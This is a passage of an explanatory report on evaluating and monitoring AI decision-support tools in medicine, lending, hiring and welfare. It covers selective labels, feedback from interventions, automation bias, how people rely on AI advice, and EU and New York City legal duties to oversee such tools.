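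A parallel review by caseworkers could have shown whether the new bias came from the model or from a change in the applicants. Pulitzer Center describes such a review, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. After the pilot, the city returned to caseworker screening, even though it had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

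## When advice changes the outcomes used to judge it

Most accuracy and fairness metrics compare advice with a reference outcome. This comparison can mislead in three ways. The organisation may see the outcome for only some of the people it decides about. Advice may prompt someone to prevent the event it predicted. And the recorded outcome may reflect unequal treatment, as when police arrest people more readily in one neighbourhood than in another.

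### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. Its scoring model rated these applicants safest, so the model looks better on past loans than it will on new applications. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender whose accepted loans gave an estimated default rate of 1.4%. In a representative sample of new applicants, 21% of those the model would have accepted defaulted.

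*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) finds the same problem in medical testing, hiring, policing and financial auditing. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains that child maltreatment hotlines have it too, because outcomes are available only for calls that staff choose to pursue.

Missing outcomes can reverse a tool's ranking of patients. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms from patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test for blocked arteries. The models predicted who would then need a stent or bypass surgery. Among the tested patients, they scored 0.74 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Among emergency patients who did not have the test, they scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting major cardiac events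 within 30 days, so the patients they ranked as safer tended to do worse.

This is probably because doctors seldom send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for catheterisation unless something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. A normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease among tested patients, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat it as a warning sign. Models trained on types of heart attack that usually show on an ECG did much better in untested patients, at 0.68 to 0.71. Cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for the missing diagnoses, because they can have other causes.

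Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses a simple case to show that more data of the same kind cannot solve the problem. Suppose a lender knows the outcomes for a quarter of applicants, half of whom repaid. A model that predicts repayment for everyone and one that predicts default for everyone are each right for half of these applicants. If all the other applicants would have repaid, the first model is right for 87.5% of the population and the second for 12.5%. If they would all have defaulted, the figures are reversed. More records from the same process would leave both possibilities open.

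Fairness figures have the same weakness. In a lending simulation, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) found that methods designed to reduce unfairness did no better than an ordinary learning algorithm when they had outcome data only for approved borrowers.

### When treatment works

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a tool that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond to an alert with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure does not drop, the alert is logged as a false alarm.

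Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The tool flags 80 of them and 120 others, so its positive predictive value is 80 / 200 = 40% and its sensitivity is 80 / 100 = 80%. If treatment prevents half of the deteriorations among flagged patients, 40 flagged patients still deteriorate, as do the 20 the tool missed. The measured positive predictive value falls to 40 / 200 = 20% and the measured sensitivity to 40 / 60 = 67%, although the tool identifies at-risk patients as well as before.

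Suppose the hospital has two groups of 1,000 such patients, A and B, and treatment works less well in group B, perhaps because staff respond more slowly to alerts about those patients.

| | No treatment | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of events prevented among flagged patients | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 | 72 |
| All patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 | 92 |
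| Measured positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 78% |

On a dashboard, the tool looks more accurate for group B, which it helps least. This would set off a fairness alarm, but staff would probably conclude that the tool was failing group A. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) warns that actions taken in response to a model can distort its fairness metrics in this way.

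Retraining on these outcomes could harm patients. The new model would predict an average risk of 20% for the flagged patients in group A. If the hospital sent alerts only for risks above 30%, many of these patients would no longer get an alert and would lose the treatment that had kept their risk down.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a tool whose true accuracy never changed. When the tool raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity differed from the true value by about 40%, and its measured positive predictive value by about 65%.

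### When harmful advice looks accurate

Advice can also bring about the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital gives it only to those a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

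As an invented example, suppose the two types of tumour are equally common. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. If the policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, their survival drops to 20%. The model's score for ranking patients by survival would then rise from 0.60 to 0.71, because withholding treatment caused more deaths among the patients the model ranked low.

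Whether a rising score is a bad sign depends partly on whom doctors treated before launch. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in their simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has been useless for decisions because it has not changed outcomes.

In intensive care, doctors who expect a comatose patient never to recover may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then appears to confirm the forecast. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, because doctors had limited their treatment or they had another fatal complication.

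### Records that reflect unequal treatment

Sometimes every person has a recorded outcome, but the record is less accurate for one group. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have an illness, and doctors diagnose 90 of them in group A and 60 in group B. The records list the other ill people as healthy. A model trained on past diagnoses recognises 80% of the cases that doctors diagnose and none of those they miss. Its sensitivity measured against these records is 80% in both groups, but it finds 72 of the 100 ill people in group A and 48 of the 100 in group B.

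Arrest records can hide a gap in the same way, as past spending did in the care-management algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats such cases as a measurement problem, in which the label in the data differs systematically from the outcome people care about. Hiding the advice from staff would not help, because the same doctors and police officers would still produce the records. The organisation needs an outcome measured equally well in both groups, for example by testing a random sample of people from each.

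### Withholding advice at random

The most direct way to find out what would happen without a tool's advice is to withhold it from some people at random. In the worked example, a hospital could hide one alert in ten. Of the 20 patients affected, eight would deteriorate instead of four. The estimated positive predictive value would be correct on average, at 40%, but its 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 61%. Hiding 200 alerts would narrow the interval to between 33% and 47%, but it would also lead to 40 deteriorations that treatment would have prevented.

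Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate how many people should not be given a model's score when the aim is to retrain the model. Their example is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. In a population with about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they would withhold the score from roughly 10,000 to 13,000, depending on the method. These women would still get ordinary care, but without the score, doctors would be worse at choosing who should take aspirin. The figures rest partly on synthetic data, because the researchers did not have the original patient records.

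Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding scores from one group of patients can be the more ethical choice, because it confines the harm to that group, whereas a badly updated score misleads doctors about everyone. Ansari and colleagues object that once a tool is part of standard care, patients without it may be at risk or get less than their fair share of attention. Which concern matters more depends on how much the alerts help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that withholding is difficult to arrange for tools that predict readmission or death.

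Lenders can observe outcomes for applicants they would normally reject by approving some loans at random and accepting the extra defaults. Kozodoi and colleagues used such loans from the lender Monedo to test an alternative, which uses an existing score to fill in likely outcomes for rejected applicants. When they ignored rejected applicants, their estimates of how well the model ranked borrowers were off by 0.12 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The alternative reduced this error to 0.01.

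Randomisation can also show whether advice affects outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before a model is launched, then comparing the outcomes. If the event rates in the two groups are a and b, each group needs about this many people:

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

A test needs about 40 people per group to have roughly an even chance of detecting an effect that cuts the event rate from 40% to 20%, and about 1,570 per group for one that cuts it from 10% to 8%. A better chance of detecting either effect would require larger groups.

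### Running the tool silently

Running a model silently, as the CHARTwatch team did before launch, avoids the feedback because staff never see the predictions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a similar test in the UK's National Health Service, where radiologists could not see the AI's output and so could not rely on it too much.

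Silent running can reveal technical faults and measure accuracy on current patients. But it cannot directly show whether a tool saves time or changes clinical decisions, according to *High Time for Pathology AI*. Patients get no benefit while the tool is silent, and the test results go out of date after launch. A hospital can test a new version silently alongside the old one, but the old version's alerts still change the outcomes used to judge the new one.

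### Asking experts what would have happened

Experts can read a random sample of cases and estimate the outcomes that nobody observed. For each of the 1,429 uncertain patients in Shen's study, three to five experts estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

The experts' estimates revealed a difference that the usual test had missed. The two models were about equally good at ranking patients with known outcomes (0.882 and 0.884). For the uncertain patients, one model's predicted chances of recovery differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points and the other's by only 5. However, the model closer to the experts gave much less accurate probabilities for patients with known outcomes.

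Expert review takes a lot of clinicians' time, and their estimates are still opinions. If the experts are as pessimistic as the doctors who withdrew treatment, they will make the same mistake.

When an outcome exists but is missing from the organisation's records, staff may be able to recover it elsewhere, such as from another hospital. Mansouri tested which outcomes to look up first by hiding known loan repayments. Recovering about 16% of them at random removed 16% of the uncertainty about the model's largest errors. Choosing the ones that could most affect the estimate removed 61%.

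### Causal adjustment

A hospital can instead estimate how many events its alerts prevented and add them back. In simplified form, Ansari and colleagues' formulas are:

true positive predictive value = measured value + prevented events / alerts

true sensitivity = 1 − missed events / (observed events + prevented events)

In the worked example, these give 20% + 40 / 200 = 40% and 1 − 20 / (60 + 40) = 80%, the correct figures. No patient loses the benefit of the tool, but the results depend on an accurate estimate of prevented events. If the hospital believed that treatment prevented a quarter of events instead of half, it would calculate a positive predictive value of 27%. If it used half for both groups, which is correct only for group A, it would get 40% for A and 72% for B, doubling the false gap.

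Estimating the effect of treatment requires comparing treated and untreated patients who are otherwise alike. Doctors may know things not in the records, such as how ill a patient looks, and no statistical test can rule this out. The formulas also assume that the tool influences doctors only through its alerts. If doctors treat almost everyone the tool flags, hardly any untreated patients are left for comparison, so adjustment becomes harder as doctors trust the tool more.

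*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that looking only at untreated patients can raise the number of false alarms, because most of these patients had low predicted risks.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to monitor a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. A doctor who sees the prediction can book a follow-up appointment after five days or discharge the patient without one. In simulations, the researchers made the model's predictions worse partway through and measured how quickly each monitoring method detected the decline.

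A monitor that did not adjust for the feedback detected problems at inconsistent speed. It was the fastest when predictions got worse for all patients, partly because its measured positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went live, but it was among the slowest in some other scenarios. Of the monitors that did adjust, the quickest checked whether predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients, instead of tracking the average share of correct predictions. Its alarms are harder to interpret because slightly wrong risks in a small group can trigger one.

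Assigning follow-up appointments at random sped up detection when the model had become inaccurate for patients who got an appointment, because few patients got one in ordinary use. But it slowed detection when the model had become inaccurate for patients without one. Feng and colleagues consider data from ordinary use a reasonable choice for this tool, provided that the records contain everything relevant to the doctor's decision. Ansari and colleagues point out that such monitors can detect a change in performance but not measure its size.

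### Comparing systems with compliance data

Regulators and hospitals also collect incident reports. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that these reports can be used to compare systems only if the systems match in how much they were used (exposure), the conditions they were used in (domain) and how events got into the record (capture). US crash reports for self-driving cars, for example, do not adjust for miles driven, and companies differ in how much they learn about each crash.

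Suppose hospital A logs 30 incidents of harmful AI advice in a year and hospital B logs 10. If A's tool gave 100,000 recommendations and B's gave 10,000, B has the higher rate, at 10 per 10,000 compared with 3. But B's tool isn't necessarily worse. B may use it in intensive care, where mistakes do more damage, or may have a reporting button beside every recommendation while staff at A must fill in a separate form. Overrides also affect the count, because a doctor who rejects dangerous advice may prevent the incident that would have revealed it.

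Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which means stating the claim first and then specifying the outcome, exposure, conditions and data collection needed to support it. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it. They also note that the company running a system often has both the best data on its use and a stake in the result, so they recommend open methods and, where possible, independent replication.

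## How people respond to AI advice

A tool's advice can be fair and still lead to unfair decisions, because people may follow it more readily for one group than for another. Suppose a lender's tool recommends approving 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. If loan officers turn down 5 of those men and 15 of those women, and approve nobody the tool rejected, 45 men and 35 women get loans. People can also correct unfair advice. Suppose a second lender's tool recommends approving 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and the officers follow that advice but also approve another 18 women because they notice income that the tool left out. A dashboard needs to show the gap in final decisions as well as in recommendations, because a comparison of recommendations alone would pass the first lender and flag the second.

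In some US courts, judges' responses to risk scores have added to racial disparities. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, cite an analysis finding that judges' use of a risk score in Kentucky widened racial gaps in pretrial decisions. In Broward County, Florida, judges penalised Black defendants more harshly than White defendants for crossing into a higher risk category.

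### Measuring reliance and influence

The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that people follow, and the override rate is the share they don't. Software can log both automatically, but neither rate measures whether people were right to follow or override a recommendation. In this invented example, two doctors each receive 100 yes/no recommendations, 20 of them wrong.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
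|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 76 | 64 |
| Right advice overridden | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong advice followed | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 16 | 4 |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% |
| Correct decisions | 92% | 68% |

An override rate doesn't show whether people reject the right advice. Suppose two doctors equally often override a tool that is right 80% of the time. One rejects most of the bad advice and does better than the tool, while the other rejects mostly good advice and would do better by always following it. An override rate can also hide unfairness. Loan officers who override 20% of recommendations for each sex might be turning rejections into approvals for men and approvals into rejections for women.

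Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. To measure it, researchers ask for a person's own answer before showing the advice, since someone who agrees with a tool may have reached the same answer alone. They then calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

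Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was right, physicians who had first answered wrong switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). Physicians who had first answered right kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong (65%). They gave up the right answer in the other 17, which the rise in average accuracy does not show.

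A dashboard usually can't calculate these rates, because staff see the advice before they record a decision. An organisation can still estimate them by asking staff to record their own judgment first in a sample of cases.

Influence is how far the advice moved the first judgment. For numerical judgments, a common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final judgment − first judgment| / |advice − first judgment|

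If a judge first puts a defendant's risk at 30%, sees a score of 50% and settles on 45%, the judge has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the score, so the weight of advice is 0.75. For yes/no decisions, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, use an influence index, which is the difference between people's agreement with the AI before and after they see its advice, corrected for chance. They applied it to four medical studies with, by their count, 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, though the samples they describe add up to 314 clinicians. Two of the studies had almost the same rate of agreement with the AI but very different levels of influence.

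| | Spine X-rays | Knee MRI scans |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 72% | 71% |
| Decisions that changed after the advice | 24% | 6% |
| Influence index | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Odds of a correct decision, relative to before the advice | 2.00 | 1.06 |

The radiologists reading MRI scans mostly agreed with the AI because they had reached the same answers themselves. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer several times as often as they switched. The X-ray figures are imprecise because they come from seven orthopaedists who each read 12 images. Most of the studies also used a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers chose.

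Campagner and colleagues also combine the patterns into a single score for appropriate influence, which is harder to interpret. The X-ray study scored −0.22, which is worse than chance, even though the advice doubled the odds of a correct decision. One possible reason is that when the doctor and the AI are both right from the start, a case raises the score only if the doctor becomes more confident, which a doctor who was already certain cannot do.

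### Automation bias and language models

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

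Language models may make the problem worse because they write fluently and confidently, although the review found no study that tested this directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

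NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT. Physicians who got error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning and those who got flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If those errors did not affect scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

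Warnings can reduce the harm from wrong AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw two warnings. The first showed the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and the second showed an accuracy rating for each case, with a traffic light, based on the average from three other language models. The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two warnings separately.

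Citations and explanations do not reliably protect people from wrong advice. Physicians in Chanda's study kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The comparison was not randomised, so physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

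Automation bias causes fewer errors when the tool is seldom wrong. In the lung pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists made a harmful switch to its wrong answer in 12 of those 120, or one in ten. The pathologists therefore also resisted wrong advice better than the mammogram readers did, but an AI's natural errors may be easier or harder to spot than errors researchers plant.

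### When the advice discriminates

A discriminatory AI recommendation can be hard to spot because it may not contradict anything in the applicant's file, whereas a doctor can check a wrong diagnosis against the patient's symptoms. EU law still relies partly on human oversight to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals would correct biased AI advice about hiring and lending.

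First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The researchers used these results to train a "generic" and a "fair" AI for each task. The generic AIs used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The fair AIs left out both characteristics. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with no AI, a fair AI or a generic AI. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

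Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI this bias disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

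The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But a small influence in the same direction across thousands of choices was enough to reverse the gender gap. An organisation therefore cannot assume that frequent overrides protect it from a biased tool.

Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025), in *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, studied whether people accept advice that matches their own bias. They recruited 280 members of the public, half to make decisions about credit and half about parole. Participants judged ten people, saw the AI's recommendation for each, and then made a final decision. In the credit task, one AI approved 40% of both men and women, and the other approved 60% of men and 20% of women. Participants overrode the AI less often when their initial approval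 rates for men and women were close to the AI's. The researchers conclude that people can turn fair recommendations into unfair decisions when the AI's bias does not match their own.

Their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the measure that predicted overrides mixes bias with leniency. Suppose the AI approves 40% of each sex. A participant who approves 60% of men and 20% of women differs from the AI by 20 points for each sex. A participant who approves 70% of both differs by 30 points, so they count as a worse match despite having no gender bias. A second measure compared only the gaps between men and women, and it did not significantly predict overrides in either task.

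Zipperling and colleagues also counted every final decision that differed from the AI's as an override. A participant who ignored the advice, but whose first answers happened to match it, would appear to have relied on it. The study found that when the gender gap in participants' first decisions was closer to the AI's, the gap in their final decisions was too. But people who ignored the AI and kept their first decisions would produce the same pattern.

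### Recruiters on a live platform

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) found that recruiters reduced an AI's gender gap in real work. The study covered 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of CVs and contact suitable people. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can check or skip before searching for themselves. The researchers divided the share of available women who were contacted by the share of available men who were, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

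| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates, if contacted automatically | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates from recruiters' own searches | 0.876 |

The AI's choices alone would be a warning sign under the 80% rule, but the recruiters' choices would not. Recruiters narrowed the gap even though the platform hid names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny helped. When recruiters checked the list, the ratio rose from 0.734 among candidates they saw to 0.783 among those they clicked on and 0.854 among those they contacted.

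It is less certain that a recruiter working with the AI does better than a recruiter alone. Recruiters decided for themselves when to check the AI's list, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy. The AI's own top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, so the ratio must have been about 0.68 where recruiters skipped it. This difference of about 0.03 existed before recruiters selected any candidates, and it could explain most of the 0.04 difference between the two groups of recruiters.

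### Why people correct some advice and copy other advice

The professionals in Gaudeul's experiment copied an AI's bias, while recruiters at Jobindex reduced the bias in AI recommendations. Their working conditions may explain the difference, but neither study varied those conditions.

The professionals in Gaudeul's study saw only the characteristics the generic AI had used, so they had little to add except their own preferences. Jobindex recruiters, by contrast, could search more than 180,000 CVs and find people the AI had missed. Extra information is not always enough, though. Doctors choosing patients for the care-management programme described earlier had more information than the algorithm that predicted cost, but they did little to correct it.

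People also need to recognise when advice is wrong. Green and Chen asked members of the public to predict outcomes for defendants and loan applicants with a risk score to help them. The score usually made their predictions more accurate, but participants could not judge its accuracy or their own, and did not rely on it more when it performed better. They also responded to it in racially biased ways. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that junior and non-specialist clinicians agree with wrong advice more often.

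Incentives may have discouraged Gaudeul's professionals from correcting the bias. Their pay depended on choosing people who would perform well, and the generic AI was more accurate than the fair one (92% against 85% for lending, measured without a separate test set). In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. At Jobindex, more equal lists of candidates got no fewer positive replies, so recruiters did not have to choose between fairness and positive replies.

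Having more time also helps, but only if people use it to check the advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under mental strain. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 75 minutes for six cases, but flawed advice still misled them.

Finally, someone who sees one pair of applicants at a time may not notice that most of the rejected applicants are women. A running count of final decisions by group would make the pattern visible, though none of these experiments tested one. Gaudeul's participants asked for feedback on whether their decisions were right and clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

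### Is reliance too narrow a measure?

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures of trust, reliance and acceptance miss much of what makes advice useful to clinicians. A doctor may follow part of a recommendation, or use the AI's explanation to justify a decision to a colleague. Even a wrong diagnosis from the AI may prompt a test that helps the patient. An alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered the treatment is useless, but it would count as a success in an acceptance rate.

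One recommendation is to measure whether the AI helps clinicians reach their wider goals, in studies that resemble normal work. For example, radiologists could write a diagnosis in their own words instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's. The objection to judging a tool by whether people rely on its advice matters most for open-ended clinical advice. When a tool recommends approving or refusing a loan, following or rejecting that recommendation is most of the decision, so reliance is a better guide to the tool's effect.

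Even with a better outcome measure, the result depends on what the clinician using AI is compared with. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* recommends a comparison with a clinician working alone, which shows whether the AI helps. Comparing the clinician using AI with the AI alone shows whether the clinician helps. In the trials summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors using GPT-4 did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone, and Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) raises the possibility that doctors could make the results worse. However, a reviewer who lowers a tool's average accuracy might still make it fairer by narrowing its gap between groups.

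## Legal duties to monitor and oversee

The European Union has adopted detailed duties to monitor and oversee AI decision support, but most do not apply until December 2027 or later. New York City already requires employers to publish a fairness calculation for some hiring tools, though a state audit found the city's enforcement ineffective. In EU law, a provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is one that uses it, such as a bank or hospital.

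| Rule | Who must act | What they must measure or check | How often | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | No metric, but people must be able to monitor, override and stop the system | No interval | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | The system's operation, following the provider's instructions | No fixed interval | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | Performance and continued compliance | Throughout the system's life | Not in practice |
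| New York City Local Law 144 | Employer, through an independent auditor | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Every year | Yes |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest operating rules for "high-risk" systems. These include tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, as well as AI in products that need an independent safety check, such as many medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

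Some tools may escape these duties for much longer. If a provider lawfully sells a hiring tool before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Until then, the provider can keep selling the same model to new customers. A private company therefore has a reason not to redesign a biased tool. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without a significant design change.

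Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to ignore or reverse the advice and stop the system. Deployers must appoint people with the competence, training and authority to do this, according to the copy of the law in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at work, as the Commission's *Article 26* page sets out.

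Deployers must also monitor the system and report serious incidents immediately. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The definition of a serious incident in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can count even if no one is injured.

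The law requires deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other rules provide otherwise. This may be too short to judge the advice. A hospital using the falls tool described earlier has to wait six months to learn whether a patient has returned with a fall, so if it deleted its logs at the minimum, it would lose each score just as the outcome became known.

Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of credit-scoring and some insurance tools must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. They must state which groups are likely to be affected, what risks those groups face, and what staff will do if the harm occurs. They must update the assessment when the facts change, but the article does not require them to measure error rates for the groups they name.

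Providers have a separate duty to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. The European Commission's *Article 72* page gives 2 September 2027 as the deadline for guidance and a template. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to require a template, so that providers could adapt their plans. As a result, companies selling similar tools may track different metrics, and customers may be unable to compare the tools. Lawmakers did not postpone the chapter of the Act that contains Article 72, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply.

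None of these articles sets a maximum fairness gap, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act gives no specific guidance on how much unequal treatment is unacceptable. Providers must document accuracy for particular groups, but someone else has to decide whether the differences matter.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

The EU's limits on using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, make some fairness gaps hard to measure. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. Since 27 July 2026, Article 4a has extended this permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. A bank can now rely on Article 4a to check a credit tool for ethnic bias after deployment.

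The permission is narrow because it covers only processing that is strictly necessary. The Commission had proposed a simple test of necessity, but lawmakers restored the stricter one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It could show, for instance, that neighbourhood labels hide much of a gap, as in the earlier example. It must also restrict and document access, prevent other parties from accessing the data, and delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

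Two of these conditions fit poorly with long-term monitoring. It can take years to collect enough cases from a small group, so deleting data early could make it impossible to detect a later change. The ban on access by other parties could rule out designs with an independent third party, like the InfoJobs one, unless they rely on applicants' consent, which is a separate legal basis. Article 4a also states that it does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

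### New York City's impact ratio

Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

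Suppose ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the tool selects three women and four men for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women, but the law does not require figures for age or disability.

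A ratio of 0.75 fails the 80% rule described earlier. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. With only 20 applicants, the figure is weak evidence of a real difference. If one more woman had been offered an interview, the ratio would be 1, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 32 percentage points in women's favour to 52 in men's. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the same rates would be hard to attribute to chance.

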